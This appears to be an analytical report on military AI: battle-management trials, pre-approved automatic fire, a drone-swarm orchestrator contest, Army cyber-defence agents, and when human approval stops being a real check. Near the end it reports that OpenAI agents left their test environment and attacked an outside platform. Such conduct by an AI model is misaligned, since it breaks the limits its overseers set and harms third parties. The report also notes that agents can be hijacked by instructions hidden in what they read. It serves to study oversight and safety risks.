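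The times that Major General Robert Claude gave for this trial in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) imply that the machines were 120 times as fast as the humans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, said they were sixteen times as fast. He also reported thirty times as many options, while the general's figures were ten from the machines and three from the humans. One official may have been describing how long the software took to produce a list and the other how long a crew took to decide, but the published accounts do not explain the difference.

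Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 solutions per problem in about three minutes. No operator can read 300 solutions in that time, so in practice the operator chooses among the few that the software ranks highest.

Some of the options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a tool that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A reviewer could easily miss this error because the proposal does not look absurd. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, a single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. If an officer took a minute to check each of ten options, the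 checks would use up nearly two thirds of the time the software had saved.

General Claude said people would still have to check the options and make the decisions for the foreseeable future. He expected a slower coding effort, with time for testing, to produce better results (Blumenstein, 2025, *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*).

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, that 97 percent of the best tool's options in the third trial were viable, compared with 48 percent of people's. In July, the software's errors were similar to people's. If people did about as badly then as in the third trial, the software did not achieve much by matching them.

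Ohlund himself listed reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The American, Canadian and British operators faced unfamiliar problems under deliberate stress, with unclassified substitutes for their usual data, and one had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated every narrative in the briefing pack so that its software could read them. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing that as the data changed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operations, and each covered just one of the 13 battle management decisions.

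The comparison is also between the best tool and people's typical results, and the official account gives no scores for the other tools. Henley adds that staff had to introduce weather by hand because the simulation could not fully represent it. The 97 percent figure is therefore little help in judging whether the tools still had July's problem with clouds.

Raft appears to be the only participant that has publicly said its software used language models. It demonstrated StarSage, which it calls an agentic battle management system, together with its AI Mission System. Raft reported a 99 percent success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds, according to Defense and Munitions. The language models were part of the AI Mission System, but StarSage made the decisions, so the models may have had no part in those responses.

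There are only hints about whether the other tools used language models. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations in the third trial, but warned about language models that don't know military jargon, which suggests that some of the tools did. But a forgotten weather factor and a one-line diagnosis of a faulty algorithm are typical of conventional software. The DASH results are best read as evidence about AI planning tools in general, since they can't show how well language models plan.

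In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools from different companies, with each tool's output feeding the next. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons for each action, and the third added the supporting forces, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. The reported gain from one task an hour to five or six comes from one captain describing his team's work. Error rates matter even more in a chain like this. If each tool were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73 percent of the time. An officer who saw only the finished plan would have trouble finding the step that went wrong.

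### What an agent would have permission to do

In the latest DASH trial, organisers changed the rules of engagement while crews were working (Edwards, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, September 9, 2026). An agent could fail by continuing with a plan that the original rules allowed but the new ones did not. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force wants to move successful tools onto the classified networks that crews would use in a war.

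*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) says that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Ohlund had earlier given an example of the permissions problem in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. An air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack and can only prepare the option for a general. If the battle manager's agent had access to every weapon on the network, it could order attacks that its user has no authority to order. Doctrine would have to settle whose authority an agent acts under, and who is responsible for it when that person's shift ends.

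*‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that experts warned in September that the US military must work out how to combat fast, reckless enemy agents that have less oversight. That is a reason to speed up approval when the enemy is acting quickly, but it doesn't make a reckless agent better at telling a target from a decoy.

### Approving shots before the targets appear

In air defence, an operator may not have time to approve each shot. Suppose a radar detects a drone 3 kilometres from a base, flying towards it at 50 metres per second, and the defenders must hit it before it comes within 500 metres. That gives them 50 seconds. If identification takes 10 seconds and the interceptor needs 15 to reach the drone, the operator has 25 seconds to decide. That is enough for one drone, but if ten arrive together, the operator has only 2.5 seconds for each. Keeping 15 seconds in reserve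 for a second shot reduces this to one second per drone.

The commander could add operators or buy longer-range radars, but it is cheaper to decide beforehand what the system may shoot at. For example, the commander might allow it, for the next four hours, to fire at any object that flies below 300 metres towards the base, sends no signal identifying itself as friendly and is classified as a drone with 95 percent confidence, provided that no crewed aircraft is within two kilometres. An operator watches and can stop it. People still decide when to use force, but before any particular target exists. Lockheed Martin has taken a step in this direction by aligning its Guam software with responses that crews plan in advance, although the software still produces recommendations.

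There is a good case for this. Officers can write the conditions without time pressure, with a lawyer and a radar specialist present, and test them on recorded flights. Many targets have nobody aboard, so firing by mistake often wastes only an interceptor, while firing late can get people on the base killed. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, compared machines with human operators in July 2026 and concluded, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

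The third DASH trial gives this view some support. An officer who rejected the best tool's plan and wrote a new one would have had only about an even chance of producing a viable one. But checking a plan is a different skill from writing one, and the published results do not include how often people caught the tools' mistakes.

Free Press, a campaigning news site, objects that Lattice compresses or replaces the time for deliberation between detection and lethal action. Operators facing ten drones at close range would have no time to deliberate even without Lattice. The objection is stronger against the conditions in the rule that a commander approves in advance. These conditions depend on the classifier, so if a light aircraft is labelled as a drone, a strict rule about drones will not protect the pilot. The conditions can also go out of date. A medical helicopter with a broken transponder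 might arrive three hours after the commander approved the rule, when nobody on duty remembers that the commander had assumed there would be no such flights. An enemy who works out the conditions can fly just outside them, or send cheap decoys that meet them until the interceptors run out.

Advance approval would be much riskier if the system relied on a language model to interpret the conditions during an attack. Officers can test a fixed condition, such as a limit of 300 metres, beforehand. But if the condition is "any aircraft behaving in a threatening way" and a language model decides which aircraft qualify, the commander is approving the model's judgement before the model has made it. It would be safer to have the model help draft the conditions, as long as people then read and test them.

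A short engagement window is also a reason to approve fire in advance only when the enemy controls the timing. The officer in the launcher case can usually wait for another drone pass or a second opinion. Lattice now carries orders for both air defence and ground attack, so a commander who allows automatic fire needs to specify the kind of target as carefully as the place and the hours.

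## Drone fleets commanded in plain language

A commander who approves automatic fire in advance can set fixed limits on height, distance and time. Orchestrator software would turn a commander's ordinary-language description of a job into tasks for many uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for such software.

The main attraction is needing fewer operators. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025, and those units fly them one at a time, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. American commanders cannot spare that many operators. The US Navy has tested groups of vehicles for over a decade, but one series of tests used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another relied on choreographed movements.

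### From a sentence to a mission

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample orders from the Pentagon's guidance for companies. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", meaning a diagonal line trailing back to the leader's left. Apart from the spacing, this order leaves little to interpret. A much harder one tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

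Orchestrator designs can vary, but any of them would have to process the second order in roughly the same way. Speech recognition turns the commander's voice into text. A language model then fills in a structured mission, a form with fields for the vehicles, the place, the action, the events that should change the action, and the finishing time. The model can look up Line Bravo on the map. "Threat" is harder to interpret, because it could mean an armed vehicle or anything the sensors fail to identify. The order also doesn't specify whether the vehicles should report, follow or attack a threat that crosses the line, and the mission has to include that instruction.

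Next, ordinary code checks the mission against limits that the operator has set, such as areas to avoid, minimum battery levels and whether weapons may fire. The Pentagon requires fleets to stay within such limits, according to NextGenDefense. The check can stop a mission that breaks these limits, but not one that stays within them and still differs from what the operator meant.

The software then divides the work among the drones. Suppose drone A is two minutes from a northern lookout post and three from a southern one, while drone B is four minutes from the northern post and nine from the southern. Sending the nearest drone first puts A in the north, and B then needs nine minutes to fly south. Swapping them gets both into place within four minutes. Standard optimisation software solves such problems reliably, so a company has little reason to use a language model for them.

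Each vehicle uses its own navigation and sensors to carry out its part, and sends back its position, its battery level and what it has seen. Enemy jamming can interrupt these reports, and it can also keep a stop command from reaching the drone. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and has been out of contact for five minutes could be anywhere within six kilometres of its last known position. In its guidance, the Pentagon therefore asks for displays that represent communications realistically, "preventing false assumptions of control".

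Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* illustrates the reporting problem with a fictional attack by three underwater drones. One drone receives an order with an authorisation code over an optical link and passes it to the other two by sound. One of the three then arms a small warhead and detonates it against the target. The remaining two receive no further signal from it and report the engagement to the watch officer, who orders them to assess the damage. The order is sensible because the signal would also stop if the drone had only lost its acoustic link.

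### Two ways to keep a road clear

Suppose a supply convoy will use a road at dusk, and its commander tells a fleet of armed drones, "Keep that road clear until we're through." In everyday English a clear road has nothing blocking it. In US Army doctrine, to clear an area is to remove all enemy forces from it. An orchestrator could produce either of these missions:

| Field | Keep the road open | Keep the enemy off the road |
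|---|---|---|
| Look for | Obstacles and stopped vehicles | Enemy vehicles |
| If a vehicle enters | Report it and follow it | Attack it if the classifier labels it military |
| Weapons | Off | On |
| Finish | When the convoy has passed | When the convoy has passed |

A farmer then drives onto the road in a pickup loaded with irrigation pipes, and the image classifier labels the pickup a rocket launcher. If the drones' mission is to keep the road open, the commander receives a picture and the convoy waits a few minutes, but if their mission is to keep the enemy off the road, a drone attacks the farmer. The wording of the order, the vehicles and the classifier's mistake are the same in both cases. The constraint check would prevent the attack only if someone had already forbidden the fleet to fire.

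A read-back could catch the misunderstanding before launch. Soldiers and pilots already repeat orders to each other for this reason. The software should describe the mission it has written rather than repeat the order, because "I will keep the road clear" has the same two meanings. It could say, "Until the convoy passes, four drones will attack any vehicle on this road that they classify as military." A commander who only wanted a warning about obstacles would notice the word "attack". The display should also highlight the road on a map, in case the commander meant a different one.

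The read-back would be safer if ordinary code built it from the mission's fields. A summary written by a language model might match what the commander meant even when the mission does not. Even a good read-back takes time to read, and a commander who has accepted forty correct ones may barely look at the next.

### The Orchestrator Prize Challenge

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched the contest on January 13 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a drone organisation within Special Operations Command. Companies had until January 25 to apply. The contest consisted of several increasingly difficult sprints. Companies could join only before the first and had to complete each one to enter the next, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026).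 Successful companies could move directly to follow-on contracts.

The submitted software had to accept speech, text or touch and work with existing vehicles from different makers after only minor modifications. It also had to cope with an intermittent connection, and might eventually have to run without the cloud. Running without the cloud would limit the choice of language model, because the largest ones need far more computing power than a vehicle in the field can carry.

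Selected companies had to be ready for testing within ten days, and the contest was due to take six months. Its five phases began with software alone and moved on to real vehicles. Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The last phrase might refer to the end of a flight or the destruction of a target, but either way the contest was meant to go well beyond controlling drones' movements.

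Most of what is public about the entrants comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg:

- SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI won a place and expected to work on the whole project. Elon Musk, who runs both, had earlier argued for a ban on offensive weapons that choose their own targets beyond meaningful human control.
- Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous vehicles, won a place with OpenAI as a partner. So did a second defence company working with OpenAI.
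- Google won a place but withdrew on February 11, after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).
- Anthropic applied and did not win a place, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. Bloomberg could not establish why.

The Pentagon announced progress on November 19, well after the six months should have ended, but gave no scores or winners. It promised to publish the results when the challenge is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement describes what the software should do for an operator, so it isn't evidence of how well any entry works.

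Swarm Forge, a separate Pentagon effort, held its first experiment on January 8. A leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. The narrator of the official video said the leader would identify what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Perhaps the leader only had to find the tanks the operator had already picked. Someone who saw only the video could easily conclude that the drone chose them.

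The Pentagon later selected 25 companies for a second Swarm Forge demonstration, scheduled for June in Florida, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026). With more companies, it could reveal problems that a short video of one success does not. But hitting a tank that a person designated tests coordination and guidance, and reveals little about whether a language model understands orders.

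A buyer would want to know how often the orchestrator writes the wrong mission and how often the operator notices. Suppose it misreads one order in 50, and the operator catches nine out of ten misreadings during the read-back. Then one order in 500 would result in a wrong mission being sent out. For a headquarters that gave 50 orders a day, that would happen about once every ten days. That rate might be acceptable for photographing bridges, but not for flying armed drones above a road that civilians use.

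### Can software translate an order without making decisions?

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology was meant only to turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions in the contest, not to operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority. Some defence officials wanted a similar limit for everyone, and told Manson that generative AI should only translate and should not control how drones behave.

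The limit would prevent some serious failures. A model whose only role is to write the mission before launch can't change the target halfway through the flight. It is also much easier to test than a model that reacts to whatever the drones meet, because testers can give it thousands of written orders and compare its missions with those that experienced officers would write.

But in the road example, the model's translation determines whether the drones attack the farmer, even though the model never operates a weapon. One way to tell translation from decision is to imagine giving the order to two good staff officers who know the situation. For "echelon left", they would write nearly the same mission, so software that writes it is only translating. If, for another order, one officer would turn the weapons on and the other would leave them off, the software has to make a choice the commander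 did not make.

The contest's aims make such choices more likely. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to command in language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", rather than by clicking through menus. Menus are slow, but they force the user to set the weapons field. An order that describes only the desired effect leaves the means to whoever carries it out. Human subordinates fill such gaps constantly, but they know much about their commander that the order doesn't state.

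An orchestrator could leave important fields blank and ask the commander to fill them in. For example, if the commander hadn't explicitly authorised an attack, it might keep weapons off and ask in one line whether to turn them on. This would be somewhat slower, but it would keep translation fairly separate from decisions about force. It works less well after launch. The Pentagon wants software that can adapt a plan to new information when jamming cuts off the human, and a model that does this is deciding what to do as well as translating orders.

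Anthropic proposed a wider role for its model than the one reported for OpenAI's. Claude would have translated the commander's intent and also coordinated the fleet, but would not have handled autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. A person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not think the work would cross its red line on fully autonomous weapons, partly because a human could still monitor and stop the system. That safeguard depends on the radio link, so it would be stronger if the drones also had to hold their fire whenever they lost contact.

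A model's developer may also find it hard to enforce a limit on its use. An OpenAI spokesperson told Manson that the two bids included the company's open-source technology, and that OpenAI would ensure any use followed its policies. If the partners run a downloaded model on their own computers, OpenAI can't switch it off or see what they connect it to, so it would have to rely on its agreements with them.

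### One approval for a whole mission

Suppose one operator directs 20 drones, and each needs a decision every two minutes about where to go or what to inspect. That leaves six seconds per decision and no time to think about the operation as a whole. Because the operator can't approve every action at that pace, they have to approve the mission instead.

As with automatic fire in air defence, someone who approves "destroy any launchers in the valley before six o'clock" agrees to attack targets that nobody has found yet. The drone fleet also lacks several checks from the launcher case: a separate decision to divert each drone, a camera operator who watches each video closely enough to say that it is the wrong truck, and a crew that can question the order to fire.

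One operator with many drones can still approve each strike if the drones search on their own and wait for a decision when they find a target. If they found four possible launchers in an hour, the operator would have an average of 15 minutes for each, which may be more attention than the officer in the launcher case could give. This stops working if 20 drones reach an enemy column together, or if jamming blocks a drone's request. The commander has to decide before launch whether a drone that loses its link should hold its fire, fly back to regain contact or attack. If it holds its fire, some targets will escape, but if it is allowed to attack, no person will review the target.

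Defense One notes that Pentagon policy is closer to requiring human judgment over such weapons than direct human control. A commander can exercise judgment over a whole mission, but the orders for a mission that lasts for hours can go out of date, just as an air defence rule can. Narrower orders would give the commander a much better idea of what the drones might hit, and would still allow one person to direct many of them. One such order might be "these two grid squares, for the next 20 minutes, and only vehicles that have launched a missile".

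### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a headquarters for this kind of warfare, the Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer would lead the command, which would bring together drone efforts now scattered across the military. A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the target for initial operational capability, when the command can begin its basic work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

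The memo also gave the Pentagon until the end of December to confer with Congress about the command's powers, and until January 7 to nominate a commander. A new unified combatant command needs authorisation in law. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo. The October target applies to the organisation and does not commit the Pentagon to having a working orchestrator by then.

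Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer, is a leader of both efforts. He signed the memo as chief operating officer of the project to create the command, and he spoke for the orchestrator programme in November. The memo set a December 4 deadline for directing the services on career fields in robotics, so the Pentagon evidently expects to need specialists. According to Breaking Defense, the orchestrator is meant to let an ordinary service member command a whole group of vehicles without special training. That person may be able to give the order, but spotting that the software has turned "keep that road clear" into an attack mission takes someone who knows what the drones can do and what the commander wanted.

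## Cyber defence and automated response

Cyber defence may be the first military work in which language-model agents routinely act before anyone approves, partly because a mistake such as disconnecting the wrong laptop can be undone, unlike a rocket launch. The US Army is already deciding which tasks to hand over to such agents.

### From an alert to a repair

If a supply clerk's account starts copying files at three in the morning from a logistics server it has never used, the response can have up to six steps.

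1. Alert. A sensor flags the copying. Fixed rules and trained classifiers have long produced such alerts automatically.
2. Triage. Someone decides whether the alert deserves attention, since the clerk may simply be working a night shift. Ordinary software can rank alerts by a score. An agent can also read the duty roster and the notes on similar alerts.
3. Diagnosis. Analysts find out what happened and how far it spread, usually by searching the records of one machine after another. An agent can run those searches as tool calls and write up a timeline.
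4. Containment. Defenders isolate the laptop, revoke the clerk's account or block traffic to an outside address. Software can do any of these in seconds, and antivirus programs already quarantine suspicious files without asking. An agent would choose which measure to use, and on which machines.
5. Repair. Defenders fix the flaw that let the intruder in, restore the files and reconnect the laptop. Many updates install automatically, but until recently programmers had to write them.
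6. Action on another party's network. Someone disables the outside server that received the files. A local defender normally has no authority to do this.

US Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations, sets graduated levels of protection for Pentagon networks. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (2025) describes the process staff use to apply these levels as largely manual, inconsistent and error-prone. It presents a prototype that isolates compromised sections of a network and checks that the change took effect. The prototype follows written policies, so it could work without a language model.

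The Army wants to go further with Project Griffin, a pilot that would use agents to triage, diagnose and contain threats. The system would separate real threats from false alarms, automatically isolate machines or block traffic, and record every action in a service ticket, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. Existing security tools, such as Microsoft Defender, would carry out its commands.

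### What an undo function is worth

An agent that acts on an alert immediately may disrupt legitimate work, but waiting for an analyst gives a real intruder more time. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *D* the damage an intruder does during the wait, and *H* the harm from acting on a false alarm. If the analyst would decide correctly, acting immediately causes less expected harm when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *D*).

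Suppose a 20-minute wait lets a real intruder cause 50 hours of extra repair work. Isolating the clerk's laptop by mistake wastes one hour, so the agent should act at once if the alert has more than about a 2 percent chance of being real. Isolating the logistics server by mistake delays deliveries and wastes 450 hours, which raises the threshold to 90 percent. If staff could notice and reverse that mistake quickly enough to waste only 50 hours, the threshold would fall to 50 percent.

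The Army has asked companies for AI cybersecurity agents that let administrators set confidence thresholds for different levels of response, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*. Administrators must also have an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds. The agents would start with seven kinds of command, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patches.

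These safeguards have gaps. A threshold of 90 percent is useful only if the agent is right about nine times out of ten when it reports that much confidence. The kill switch can't stop an action that has already taken effect, and the undo function works only after somebody notices the mistake. Undoing a command also restores the network's settings but not everything that people lost in the meantime:

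| Action | How staff reverse it | What they may not get back |
|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for ten minutes | The block expires | Urgent messages that arrived too late |
| Isolate a laptop | Reconnect it | The user's working time |
| Revoke an account | Restore it | Access during an emergency |
| Patch a live server | Reinstall the old version | Service during the failure, and perhaps some data |
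| Disable a machine on another network | They may have no way to | The owner's services and trust |

The number of actions matters too. A technician who needs a minute to reconnect one isolated laptop would need 50 hours to reconnect 3,000. An agent could therefore be allowed to isolate a few machines an hour on its own but need approval for more.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best public figures on automated repair come from a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished in August 2025. Seven finalist teams, out of 42 semifinalists, built systems to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

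The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs. They modelled most of them on old flaws but wrote them by hand, so that the language models couldn't reproduce memorised answers. A system could score points by proving that a flaw existed, patching it, judging whether somebody else's report was correct, or linking several findings about the same flaw. A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two, with fewer points for later submissions. A patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the program, and the organisers checked it against every team's proofs.

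| Measure | Result in the final |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | About $152 |

These are the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws teams identified, but 43 is 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those found. The systems found only 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier.

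DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $152 as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, not of a patch specifically. It puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 planted and real flaws that teams patched gives about $6,600 per patched flaw. That includes the cost of searching and of seven teams often doing the same work, so a single system might cost less.

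Language models were only partly responsible for the results. The second-placed team, Trail of Bits, used them only where conventional tools fell short, while third-placed Theori used them for as much of the work as it could. Another finalist relied mainly on traditional testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of inputs until one makes it fail.

A commander would also tolerate far fewer mistakes than the scoring allowed. Zhang and colleagues explain that a team with half its submissions wrong lost only 6 percent of its score on a challenge. The final did not test containment, because no intruder was active in the programs. Even a patch that took 45 minutes would often come too late to stop an attack in progress, so defenders would still have to isolate machines first.

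The teams agreed to release all seven systems for anyone to use, and DARPA and its health counterpart offered $1.4 million to help bring the technology into critical infrastructure. Language models have improved so much since August 2025 that the results are now best read as a minimum for what such systems can do. The Army has since started putting agents on live networks.

### Agents on military networks

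Cyber Command requested $138 million for AI in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The money would fund attack planning and intelligence analysis as well as defence, so it is a poor measure of how much defenders plan to automate. In June the command's head told Congress that many of its AI pilot projects were "having operational impacts today" (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*), but he was speaking of AI in general, and some of those projects may not involve agents. Cyber Command also works with DARPA to move new tools into operations faster.

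In April, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, which started with nearly a dozen people and builds agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or network analyst. The command has now planned a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents first work in an isolated test environment. People check and retrain them, and over time let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network.

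Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that for now a human is in the loop for all of this work. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Deciding task by task makes sense because an agent that is reliable at sorting alerts may still be bad at choosing which server to isolate. Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, but he did not compare their mistakes.

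The command plans to reduce guardrails step by step as the agents learn. Even after 300 independent actions without a mistake, an agent's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, an agent that then took 1,000 unsupervised actions a day could make ten mistakes daily.

Project Griffin is at an earlier stage. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the $2.6 million pilot (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in August that the agents would respond with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged policy and legal questions. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* describes two related projects. One would let Panoptic Junction, an existing threat-detection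 tool, act on what it finds. The other would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its suppliers.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, according to an August report by the evaluator METR. Agents with network access can therefore reach systems that nobody asked them to touch, even when their developers believe the agents are isolated. Military agents might behave differently, because they may run on different models, with narrower permissions and on networks with other barriers. Eubank said none of his command's agents had strayed.

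Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, called the incident "eye-opening". He argued that the same defences keep out an AI system whether or not anyone intended the attack, according to Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*. His argument is reassuring about agents trying to get in from outside, but an agent that defends the network already has access, so safety depends on what its permissions allow it to do.

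An enemy could also try to turn a defensive agent against its owner. In Pentagon testimony to Congress, Sutton (2026) warned that AI models are vulnerable at every point in their supply chains, from training data to deployment. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, write that agents can fail to keep their instructions separate from the material they read, which they identify as a basic weakness. This is a particular problem in cyber defence, where an intruder may have written some of that material.

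### When a defensive action causes harm

The most immediate danger is that an agent shuts down something its own side needs. Suppose the logistics server also carries the drone video in the launcher case. An agent that isolates the server to stop the copying could cut off the officer's video just as the launcher drives into the village. Staff might restore the server within five minutes, but by then the drone's operator could have lost track of the launcher. An enemy who understood this might set off a false alarm to make the defenders disable their own system.

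Stanton wants agents and automatic configuration changes because he doubts that people can keep pace with AI-enabled attacks. But he warns that one automatic change can have serious second- and third-order effects in a network that forces are using to fight. He would standardise the networks first, so that staff can see which systems depend on each other. Until then, commanders could list the systems that an agent must not isolate without approval. The list would need regular updates, since a server that handles only spare-parts data today may carry targeting data next month.

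Defenders can block a hostile address without knowing who is behind it, so blaming the wrong state is a danger mainly when they act outside their own network, such as by retaliating. Rudd told Congress that foreign adversaries often work through American-owned systems without the owners' knowledge. An agent that disabled the machine an attack seemed to come from might therefore hit an American company, or a hospital in a neutral country. That country's government might treat the damage as an American attack.

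The Army is nevertheless exploring agents for use on adversaries' networks. Documents obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describe an early programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would move through these networks and neutralise targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, so any requirement for human approval would have to come from elsewhere. The case for quick automatic containment doesn't apply to these agents, because their users may be unable to reverse the damage or even see all of it.

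Two automated defenders could also mistake each other for attackers. For example, a faulty program on one state's military network might send strange traffic to another's. The second network's agent would block the traffic and send queries back to find the cause. The first network's agent would classify those queries as preparation for an attack, block them and send its own queries, which the second agent would treat as confirmation that it was under attack. If each round took ten seconds, the agents would complete 60 rounds in ten minutes, possibly before officers on either side had joined a call.

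If two governments' cyber defence agents react to each other and can only block traffic and send queries, their networks end up unable to reach each other, which staff can fix in the morning. If either agent can disable machines on the other side, a software fault could lead to a real attack, and each government might have records that seem to prove the other started it. A fixed rule requiring a person's approval before an agent sends anything to a foreign network could stop this early.

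## When human approval stops being a real check

A rule that requires a person's approval works only if that person would notice and stop a bad proposal. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals and ten are wrong. An officer who accepts them all stops none of the mistakes. One who rejects ten at random will seem from the log to be reviewing carefully, but on average will stop only one mistake and leave a tenth of the accepted proposals wrong. To tell whether review works, readers need to know the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, and public accounts of Maven and Agent Network do not include it.

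### What a reviewer needs

*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to the armed services committees of Congress, asks that whoever approves an attack have enough time and information for real judgement. An officer can have both and still be unable to stop a bad strike. The officer also needs a real alternative, the competence to judge the proposal, the authority to refuse it, and software that does nothing if the officer doesn't respond. In the launcher case, any of these conditions can disappear even if the officer still has an approval button.

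Review time is the easiest factor to measure. If the file on a target takes four minutes to read and a new one arrives every 90 seconds, one officer can read only 15 of the 40 files that arrive each hour. Unless the officer can slow the queue or call in help, he or she must either glance at the other 25 or leave them waiting.

More reading time helps little if the agent chose everything on the screen. The officer might open every image and intercept behind the proposal and find them consistent because the agent never retrieved a report of decoys in the valley. To catch that omission, the officer needs a source the agent doesn't choose, such as a radio call with the camera operator or a search by the officer's own staff.

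A list of three options may leave an officer only one real decision. Suppose the software puts the rocket battery and the aircraft at the top, and continued surveillance at the bottom with a warning that the launcher will probably escape. The officer is then mostly choosing a weapon rather than deciding whether to attack at all.

Competence can fade without anyone noticing. Someone who spent years identifying vehicles in drone video may see that the agent has merged two trucks into one. A successor who has only confirmed the agent's labels may miss the error, despite holding the same rank and certificate.

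An officer who is formally allowed to reject a target is under pressure to approve it if approval takes one click while rejection requires a written justification and brings a call from the commander. A headquarters that compares its targeting cells by how many targets they process per shift puts similar pressure on the officer without changing the software.

If a system launches a strike unless an officer objects within sixty seconds, its design openly makes the strike the default. A system that waits for approval can have the same effect less visibly. By the time the officer sees the proposal, the agent may have already moved the drone, reserved the rockets and requested clear airspace. With only the officer's approval missing, refusing seems to need more explanation than approving.

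Agents can weaken several of these conditions at once. Richard and colleagues argue that when agents adapt and delegate work to each other, the operator's understanding of the system becomes outdated, and the operator has less time to step in and more to supervise. Having an operator present therefore does not prove that there is oversight.

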